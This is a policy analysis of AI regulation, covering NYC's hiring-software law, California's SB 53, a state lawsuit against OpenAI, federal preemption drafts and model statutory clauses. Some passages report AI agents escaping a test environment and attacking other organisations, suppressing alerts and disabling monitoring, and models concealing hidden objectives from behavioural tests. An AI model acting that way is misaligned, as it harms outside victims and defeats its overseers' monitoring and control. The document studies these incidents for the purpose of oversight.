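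DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned matters such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who did them and whether companies had published them properly.

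This resembles the engineers' repeat measurements in Gujarat. In New York, both reviews covered the same companies under the same law, but the two offices differed in how thoroughly they looked. The 17 problems were only potential breaches, and one company could account for several of them, so they don't imply that half of the companies broke the law. An office whose job is to find fault with another may also judge borderline cases harshly. Even so, borderline cases alone can't easily explain the gap between one and 17.

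The choice of companies matters as much as the count because DCWP took the 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified companies with published audits. Every company on the list had therefore done at least part of what the law requires, and an employer that used the software but published nothing could not have appeared on it.

DCWP's methods were part of the problem. It had a formal workbook for investigations, but its staff didn't use it for these reviews. According to National Law Review, DCWP also seldom asked the city's technology office for help in judging whether a tool falls under the law, although it had an arrangement to do so and admitted that its own technical knowledge was limited.

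### Complaints that never arrived

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, the "fire alarm" method of supervision, and received very few during the two years. A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether software made the decision, let alone whether the employer had audited the software. Even if applicants had complained, most of their complaints probably would not have reached the right office.

The Comptroller's auditors tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's telephone line for public services, with questions about hiring software. Three quarters of their calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The system didn't record most of the calls as complaints about hiring software, and the online complaint instructions were also unclear.

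In its reply to the audit, DCWP said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the office received few complaints, lost most of the test calls and had reviewed only companies with published audits. DCWP also said it relied mainly on complaints because it lacked resources. That may well be true, but using an existing workbook or asking the technology office for advice would have cost relatively little.

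Wright and colleagues had suggested a different explanation, that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate before someone complained. Timko and Schmidt, citing the Comptroller's audit, report that the law allows such investigations but DCWP rarely carried them out. The second account is more convincing because DCWP had reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative, though it seems not to have made a habit of searching for employers that stayed silent.

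DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, staff training, closer reviews of bias audits and more use of the technology office. It also agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their software where appropriate. But it declined to research why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding breaches that no one had complained about. It also did not commit to investigating all the potential breaches the auditors had found, although it said it might look at some.

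These reforms would help DCWP better handle the complaints it receives and the audits companies publish, but they would do much less about an employer that uses covered software, publishes nothing and never attracts a complaint. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits, and DLA Piper advises employers on compliance, so both firms gain business if employers expect stricter enforcement. But the two accounts agree on the central figures, and Timko and Schmidt also report DCWP's refusals, which make strict enforcement look less likely.

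### A more active agency in 2026

Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026, soon after the audit, and appointed Sam Levine, the former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as DCWP commissioner. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the mayor has since expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capacity, and it now has a research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities, and the law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

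The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine, in a speech around the beginning of October, set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing city laws. None of this required a change to the text of Local Law 144. Depending on the commissioner, the same statute can be actively enforced or nearly dormant, so its list of powers and penalties is a poor guide to how much enforcement employers will face.

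The department's list also includes subscriptions, hidden fees and personalised pricing. Far more New Yorkers know they have a grievance about these than about hiring software, which could easily come last again if complaints decide where the new staff go. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. If the people conducting it ask employers which tools they use, the department could compare the answers with the audits on employers' websites and start with the employers that have published nothing.

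## The first frontier AI safety laws

The first US laws on frontier AI safety came from the states. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53) in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act the same year, and Illinois followed in 2026 with Senate Bill 315. The Illinois law was the first in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

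SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said SB 53 did not require a report of the attack. When California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, it based its claims on much older laws.

### What California requires of developers

SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as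 property damage.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that will pass the 10^26 threshold. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table lists the main duties from the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Who sees the result |
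|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | Everyone |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers, with a summary of risk assessments from large ones | By the day of release | Everyone |
| Summarise the catastrophic risks of using models inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
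| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovering it | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

The Office of Emergency Services coordinates California's response to disasters. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The act leaves the answers to the developer and names no test that a model must pass. A developer could set its danger threshold very high and still comply, as long as it described the threshold.

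*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, defends this approach. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards while it collects evidence for firmer laws later. A statute that had prescribed particular tests in 2025 could already be out of date. But the approach depends on somebody checking the companies' claims, and SB 53 provides much less for checking those claims than for publishing them.

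### A safety plan that the developer can rewrite

Most large developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks before 2025. SB 53 turned these promises into legal duties, and a large developer that breaks its own framework can now face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This partly solves the problem of vague duties, because the state doesn't have to define "reasonable measures" if the company has already committed to specific ones.

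However, the company can also change its framework. Suppose a developer's published framework promises that outsiders will test every new model before release for its ability to help make a biological weapon. On 1 June a rival releases a better model. The developer amends its framework that day to make outside testing optional, and releases its own model without it on 2 June. It has until 1 July to publish the new framework and a justification, which could simply be that outside testing takes too long. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing.

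If the developer releases the model in June, it must publish a transparency report at the same time that states how far outside evaluators took part. If the January framework was still on its website and the developer claimed to be following it, the attorney general could call that claim misleading. The act requires developers to comply with the framework they publish, so a court might also hold that the January version remained binding until the developer publicly replaced it, though the text doesn't settle this. A cautious developer could avoid the question by publishing the change on 1 June.

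The new framework would still have to describe the company's approach to outside assessment, but the sentence "we use outside testers where we consider it useful" would meet that requirement. Someone counting compliant developers under SB 53 would include this one in both January and July, although it had dropped its most important safeguard.

A company can weaken its duty under SB 53 by revising its safety framework, without the debate or vote a legislature would need. The main restraint is that it must publicly justify the change, which may deter a company that sells to banks and hospitals. Journalists and rivals can compare the old and new frameworks, and if the published reason differs from the one managers gave internally, an employee who opposed the change can ask why.

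The penalty also affects what developers promise, because the attorney general can enforce a specific promise much more easily than a general statement. A company lawyer would therefore prefer "we assess biological risks using appropriate methods" to a named test with a pass mark. If every developer continues to publish a framework but the frameworks become vaguer each year, the law will have encouraged symbolic compliance.

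### Who can check and who can sue

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for incident reports, review the reports that developers file and produce a yearly summary. It doesn't give the office the power to inspect a developer, demand test results or impose a fine. If a report leaves out something important, the developer "may" file an amended one, but the act doesn't let the office require it.

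The attorney general enforces the law, and nobody else can sue for the penalty. A city or customer who finds a breach can only report it and hope that the attorney general acts.

The penalty clause also applies only to large developers. A start-up with $200 million in revenue that trained a model above the computing threshold and failed to report a critical safety incident would break the law but face no penalty under SB 53. The state might be able to use its general law against unfair business practices instead. LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects the state to use that law to enforce another Californian statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data but has no enforcement clause. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging AB 2013, arguing that the state would be taking its trade secrets without compensation.

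Employees have stronger rights under SB 53 than outsiders do. Those whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report a breach, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the attorney general or a federal authority. They can sue if the company punishes them for reporting. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever used it monthly updates on the investigation.

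An engineer on a different team can rely only on the state's general whistleblower law. Legislators also removed contractors from the protection before passing the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis, although a contractor may be running the tests.

The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the risk assessments of internal models confidential. These changes don't count as formal weakening because the duties were not yet law, but they show how much a bill can lose before anyone measures compliance.

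SB 53 appropriates no money for the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general, and it imposes no levy on developers. Both offices have to pay for staff from budgets that the legislature votes on every year. Another part of the act, which sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The safety duties took effect without any such condition, so developers must file their reports even if the state has no staff qualified to review them.

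If a developer blacks out part of a published document to protect trade secrets or security, it must keep the full version for five years. This inexpensive requirement could help later investigators by preserving some evidence, but it covers only documents that the developer had to publish.

### What the public can see of the first year

Developers' incident reports, their summaries of internal risk and employees' reports to the attorney general are all exempt from California's public records law. The first official figures are due from 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin producing yearly summaries of incidents and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incident reports the office has received.

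The summaries may not reveal much either, because they have to be anonymous, and there are so few frontier developers that a detailed description of an incident would often identify the company. A total of zero would be especially hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious had happened, that developers had not reported what did happen, or that their incidents fell outside the definition. Investigators of New York City's hiring-software law had the same problem when most employers had published nothing.

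Little is public about the staff who will read the reports. One of Ziosi's co-authors joined the Office of Emergency Services after finishing work on *Trust but Verify*, so the office has at least one person who knows the subject well. The report appeared more than a year after the law passed, and it treats some basic matters as choices that California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover and how much detail a framework needs. Its authors want the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. (One co-author has since moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI, both of which SB 53 regulates.)

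The first public accusation of violating SB 53 was against OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* in February that an AI watchdog group had accused the company of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, which could have exposed it to millions of dollars in penalties. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

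The accusation shows how public disclosure under the law can work. A small organisation with no special access could compare a company's conduct with its written commitments because they were on a website. But the organisation couldn't take the dispute to a judge, who might have decided what it means to "comply with" a framework. The company denied the accusation, and unless the attorney general sues, that question remains open for every developer.

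### The incident that fell below the threshold

Officials said the July attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The main reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event.

Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, require death or bodily injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real, which on a natural reading means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of damage. A cyberattack that cost its victims $900 million and injured nobody would not meet that threshold.

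The fourth kind of incident requires no harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't occur in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether this covered the July attack. In October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The requirement might cover this too, but incident reports are confidential, so the public doesn't know whether OpenAI also reported it to the state.

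According to the Assembly analysis, legislators had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. This lightens the reporting duty and spares the office many trivial reports, but it also means the state learns of many failures only after somebody has been hurt, even though the legislature gave "ongoing and emerging risks" as the reason for requiring reports. In the European studies of borrowing limits, governments did better when someone warned them of a likely breach in time to correct it.

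The July attack was one of several incidents that SB 53 did not cover. Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, reports that AI systems at Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Reuters then linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents took over a German website.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill. That bill would have required developers to hire outside auditors, who might have noticed weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment. Newsom's spokesperson responded that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

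The act's yearly review would not fix this problem. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This will help if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to lower the reporting threshold on their own initiative. Even changes to the three definitions take effect only if the legislature passes them.

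In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal security. Engadget calls this a reversal because OpenAI had opposed "the bill in 2024". That must mean SB 1047, since Wiener didn't introduce SB 53 until January 2025.

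OpenAI's proposal would fill a gap in SB 53, which requires a public report on a model only when the developer deploys it, that is, makes it available to others. A model still in testing doesn't need a report, so the public had no right to one on the experimental models behind the July attack. The developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, but the regular summaries of those risks are confidential.

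### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company misled the public by claiming to have strong monitoring and secure test environments, and that the company broke its own internal policies.

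According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. He added that the company had worked constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

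The attorney general describes that cooperation very differently, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, treats this alleged obstruction as central to the case. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the investigation and a subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK mentions an October subpoena. Both may be right, since the complaint refers to more than one subpoena.

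If the allegation is true, two months of subpoenas from the state's attorney general didn't produce a full list of incidents. The Office of Emergency Services, which has no power under SB 53 to demand documents, would be in a much weaker position to get one.

The claims rest on California's unfair-competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public-nuisance law. The caption doesn't cite SB 53, and the opening pages of the 31-page complaint don't mention it. The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice under the unfair-competition law. It could also bring a separate claim for the penalty in SB 53.

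The choice of statutes therefore doesn't show that OpenAI complied with SB 53, or that the attorney general thinks it did. Some of the allegations resemble breaches of SB 53, which prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. But the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly ignored may not have been part of its published framework, and an assurance about test environments may not be a statement about catastrophic risk as the act defines it.

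The older laws also give judges more remedies than SB 53 does. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a money penalty, so a developer could pay it and keep testing the same way, at the risk of another penalty.

Suing under SB 53 might have brought the state more money. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe as much as a single maximum penalty under SB 53. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. As with SB 53, the deterrent depends heavily on how a court counts violations.

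The suit does show that the state can act against a developer without an AI safety law. General laws have no computing threshold, and they can cover events that kill nobody and cost less than $1 billion. But they usually apply after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. In this case the victim was a technology company that could detect the intrusion, which a smaller victim might never have noticed. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

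### Auditors and promises outside the law

The July attack also sped up legislation on auditing. In September, Newsom signed two bills that created the first state framework for independent AI auditing, according to *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* in the commentary newsletter AI Central. OpenAI had opposed four California bills, including these two, but withdrew its opposition the day before he signed them.

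AI Central is suspicious of the industry's change of heart. It argues that audits and legal duties require compliance departments that large developers can afford and small ones can't, and that none of the proposed remedies addresses the engineering mistakes behind the attack. The first point is plausible and echoes Stigler's warning that industries shape regulation for their own benefit, though a company can still be right to support a rule for selfish reasons. The second is too strong, because OpenAI's August proposal for SB 53 included monitoring models during tests and tightening internal security.

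Some of the most ambitious commitments that month were not backed by law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting third-party evaluators work inside it. Wiener joined Alex Bores, who wrote the New York law, and Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law, in asking the leading developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. The three legislators said the pact should not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

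The people who wrote the country's frontier AI laws asked for a voluntary agreement within a year of the first law taking effect. A pact can start immediately and cover conduct that no statute mentions. But its members can leave, and one developer that refuses to join gives the others a reason to leave. The verifier would depend on the companies for access, and probably for money, unless the pact provided otherwise. Auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants they audited in the same way until researchers began assigning and paying the auditors.

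Anthropic could give its commitment to outside evaluators legal force under SB 53 by writing it into its published framework. The attorney general could then seek a penalty if the company broke it. The company could still drop the commitment, but it would have to publish the change and a justification. A promise made only in an essay carries neither the risk of a penalty nor the duty to publish changes.

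Promises made outside a framework can still have legal consequences, as the California suit shows. The attorney general argues, in part, that OpenAI's own statements about its safeguards misled customers. If he wins, companies will have a stronger reason to make sure their safety claims are true, but also a reason to make fewer of them.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed one of the first broad state AI laws in 2024. It dealt with AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, rather than with frontier models. xAI and the US Justice Department both challenged it in court. Before any judge had ruled, the legislature rewrote the act, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026.

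The new law mainly requires companies to give notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is a clear case of formal weakening, and it shows that opponents don't have to win in court, because a legislature facing expensive lawsuits and industry opposition may give way first. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, so Colorado might not have kept the act even without them.

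### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

Colorado's law also faced federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law. None of these measures is a statute, and only Congress could settle the matter clearly by passing one.

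Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the most detailed attempt so far, a 269-page draft from June 2026 by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft used the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's SB 53 and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, but it filled several gaps in the California law.

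| | California's SB 53 | Federal draft of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish their own and follow it | Large developers publish their own and follow it |
| Outside audit | No requirement | A licensed auditor every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems |
| Public body | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department |
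| Funding | No sum in the act | $300 million over three years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Duration | No end date | Three years, unless Congress renews it |

The federal draft's daily penalty would greatly raise the maximum for late documents. If a developer published its framework 90 days late and a court counted one violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 million in California and $90 million under the federal draft.

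In return, states would have lost the power for three years to regulate how companies build AI systems, though they could still have regulated how people use them. The expiry date would have made the audits easier to end, because opponents could have prevented a vote on renewal instead of winning the majority needed to repeal an ordinary law. The freeze on state laws would have ended at the same time, so states could have acted again, but they would have lost three years of experience.

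Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California and Illinois laws. Duties already in force would arguably survive because they are not "new", but the bill could prevent California from lowering its reporting threshold. It would also leave generally applicable law unchanged, so suits like the one against OpenAI would probably remain possible.

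The November 2026 elections changed this bill's prospects. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. Her version would expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement.

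The new majorities are well short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto (290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate), so a stricter bill would need either the president's signature or many Republican votes. SB 53 already does not apply wherever federal law overrides it, and the Office of Emergency Services can also accept compliance with an equally strict federal standard on incident reporting. A developer that chose this route and then failed to meet the federal standard would violate California's law, even if the standard was only guidance.

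Trahan's rewritten bill would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Lawyers call this "floor preemption" because the federal law sets a minimum and states can go further. But somebody has to decide which law is stronger, which is hard when each is stricter in a different way. Suppose a state requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, but only if someone has died, while federal law allows 30 days and also covers near misses. A developer that preferred one rule could spend years in court arguing that the other did not apply.

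## What the evidence implies for drafting an AI safety law

The evidence supports some parts of an AI safety law much better than others. To show the differences, this section redrafts the one-line duty, "developers shall take reasonable measures to prevent catastrophic harm", as a set of numbered clauses. The original sentence can stay at the top of the act, so that a developer with perfect paperwork is still in breach if it behaves recklessly. The clauses are illustrative and assume that a national legislature is creating a new AI safety office.

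### Who must report, and when

The legislature first has to decide which companies the law covers.

> (1) A company that uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model is a "developer". A developer shall register with the Office within 30 days of starting the training. The Office shall publish a list of developers. The Office may change the threshold by regulation, after publishing its reasons.

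Any threshold is a compromise between the risk lawmakers care about and what officials can measure, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out.

Comparisons of laws and compliance counts strongly suggest that officials can't enforce a duty if they don't know who has it. Officials in Britain could not identify which companies owed modern slavery statements, and those in New York City could not identify which owed bias audits. In Norway, officials could see from the company register which boards fell short. There is less evidence that a list alone raises compliance.

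This step is cheap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that only a few companies will be capable of such training and that compliance will cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, includes a version of this step. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, and a state office publishes a list of those that have filed. The office still has to look for companies that never file, since they won't be on the list.

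Critics object that fixed rules for AI soon become outdated. A computing threshold could miss dangerous models within a few years, so clause (1) lets the Office change it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, also argues that a frontier regulator must be free to adapt its rules. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, but the threshold is set in the statute. Developers may lobby the Office for a higher threshold, and publishing its reasons for any change would let outsiders challenge them.

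The next clause replaces a general promise of safety with a document that has a due date.

> (2) By 31 March each year, a developer shall send the Office a list of the tests it ran for catastrophic risk, their results and what it changed in response. It shall keep the underlying data for five years.

The evidence on deadlines is mixed. British employers all reported their pay gaps within months of a fixed date, once a regulator had threatened legal action. US agencies missed all four dated duties in the AI in Government Act, which had no penalty. A date therefore seems to help mainly by making a breach obvious to somebody who can act on it. Compliance would take each developer some staff time and data storage. The stored data would help investigators after an accident even if the Office had never looked at it.

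### An office that can look for itself

> (3) The Office may, without waiting for a complaint, demand documents from a developer, question its staff and examine any of its models, including unreleased ones. Each year it shall repeat a random sample of the tests that developers have reported.

This step has the best support. Randomised trials found less theft when villages expected an audit, and a study of partly random inspections found fewer injuries at inspected workplaces. In the European data on borrowing limits, stronger enforcement bodies were associated with better compliance, even within the same country. None of this evidence is about AI, and doubling inspections in Gujarat hardly reduced pollution. Clause (3) therefore lets inspectors choose whom to inspect based on their suspicions and reserves random selection for repeat tests.

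The word "examine" matters because running a model and reading its answers can't reveal everything inspectors need to know. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that such tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals its objective during a test leaves the same record as one that never had one. They cite experiments in which tools that read a model's internal activity detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. Outside testers seldom have the access needed to use these tools. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that the methods aren't yet mature enough to establish whether a model has a hidden objective, so inspectors with full access could still miss one.

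Inspection is the most expensive step, and governments often struggle to compete with companies for AI specialists, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, suggest that exempting an oversight body from government salary caps may be wise. Governments can hire some specialists, though some critics doubt it. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests keeping the institute separate from an independent regulator, which it would advise, because enforcement powers might damage its working relationship with the companies. Some of the work needs care more than rare expertise. New York City's inspectors, for example, missed problems with hiring software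 partly because they didn't use their own workbook.

### Reports that are hard to fake

> (4) A developer shall tell the Office within 72 hours of learning that a model has evaded its controls, whether or not this caused harm. By 30 June each year the Office shall send the legislature, and publish, a report on how many inspections it made, which developers filed late and how often its repeat tests matched developers' results.

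New York also uses a 72-hour limit and lets the public report incidents. However, its definition of an incident is close to California's, and most of the categories require injury or catastrophic harm. Clause (4) drops that condition, so the Office would receive more trivial reports and would have to pay someone to sort them.

The evidence for this step is moderate and mostly indirect. European governments kept to their borrowing limits more often when someone warned them of a likely breach, and reporting duties gave British campaigners the basis for their court cases over carbon budgets. In New York, the yearly report will go to the governor and to the leaders of both parties in each chamber, which is useful because the opposition has more reason than the government to read about neglected inspections.

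Many modern slavery statements support the objection that reporting duties produce paperwork. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a related danger they call "legitimacy before protection". Published plans and lists of AI systems may build public trust before anyone can challenge a decision, and legislators may then treat the problem as solved. They haven't shown that this happens. One sign of it would be officials citing a public dashboard as proof that people are safe, or as a reason to wait. Clause (4) reduces the danger by making the Office publish the results of its own checks.

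### Who pays for enforcement

Case histories show fairly clearly that enforcement stops when funding stops, as happened in Spain. They are much less helpful for choosing how to raise the money.

The simplest way to fund an enforcement body is for the legislature to vote on its budget each year. Elected politicians then control the spending, and the agency doesn't depend on the companies it inspects for money. But inflation can shrink the budget without anyone voting for a cut. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects workplaces, received about $632 million in fiscal 2023 and the same amount in 2024. Pay and prices rose in between, so the same budget bought fewer inspections.

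A second method is to charge the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets out a budget of $971.5 million, of which the commission must recover about $818.8 million from the companies and others it regulates. Taxpayers cover most of the rest, including work on homeland security.

Those fees protect taxpayers more than the regulator, because Congress still decides each year how much the commission may spend. The 2026 budget became law almost four months into the fiscal year. Although its total budget rose, the commission expected to lose about 121 of the staff who work directly on its mission, mainly through a government resignation programme and other voluntary departures. An executive order has led it to cap what it charges for reviewing some applications.

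Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets its own fees after a yearly consultation. It needs £788.9 million for 2026/27 and will use £72.4 million of the previous year's fines to reduce the amount firms pay to £716.5 million (FCA, 2026). This is sensible, since a regulator that could add fines to its budget would have a reason to impose too many.

Companies that pay fees will also try to influence how the regulator spends them. One trade body asked the FCA to postpone an increase in minimum fees and use its reserves instead, and the FCA refused. It can refuse because so many firms pay fees, including more than 13,000 in a single category of consumer credit. An AI safety office might have only five payers, and if one developer supplied half the money, the office could hardly ignore that developer's threat to move abroad.

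The objection that companies capture the agencies that regulate them is strongest here. A fixed formula helps because developers then can't bargain over the total. An outside auditor with no stake in the industry, such as the State Comptroller who exposed New York City's weak enforcement, also helps. Neither prevents inspectors from hoping for jobs at the companies they inspect, so the Office would also need a waiting period before inspectors could take such jobs.

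Ring-fencing, the third method, gives the regulator money that doesn't depend on a yearly vote. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, up to a legal limit. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. The bureau's funding requests grew from $161 million in 2011 to $729 million in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget*, but they rose and fell with changes in leadership.

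Congress then passed a 2025 statute that cut the bureau's funding limit for that year from $823 million to $446 million, a reduction of 46 per cent (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Later in the year the bureau's own leaders stopped asking for money. They argued that the bureau could draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits and that the Federal Reserve had none, according to Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB’s Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction*. A judge called this a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau (Fortune, 2025). In March 2026 a second judge ordered the bureau to keep requesting funds, with no end date, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026).

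Ring-fencing therefore protects a regulator from an inattentive legislature, but not from a hostile majority or from a director who won't collect the money. The next clause combines ring-fencing with an industry levy and makes collection compulsory.

> (5) Developers shall together pay a levy of $30 million a year, rising with wages. The Office shall set each developer's share in proportion to its revenue and collect the levy each January. The Office may spend the levy without a further vote.

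That sum would pay for 40 specialists at $400,000 each, including overheads, and leave $14 million for computing and outside audits. If the developers had combined revenue of $60 billion, the levy would take 0.05 per cent of it, so a company with revenue of $500 million would pay $250,000. New York will also charge large developers proportionate shares of the full cost of running its law. Because clause (5) fixes the total, the Office's income wouldn't fall if a developer went bankrupt, though the others would pay more.

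### Penalties that grow with the company

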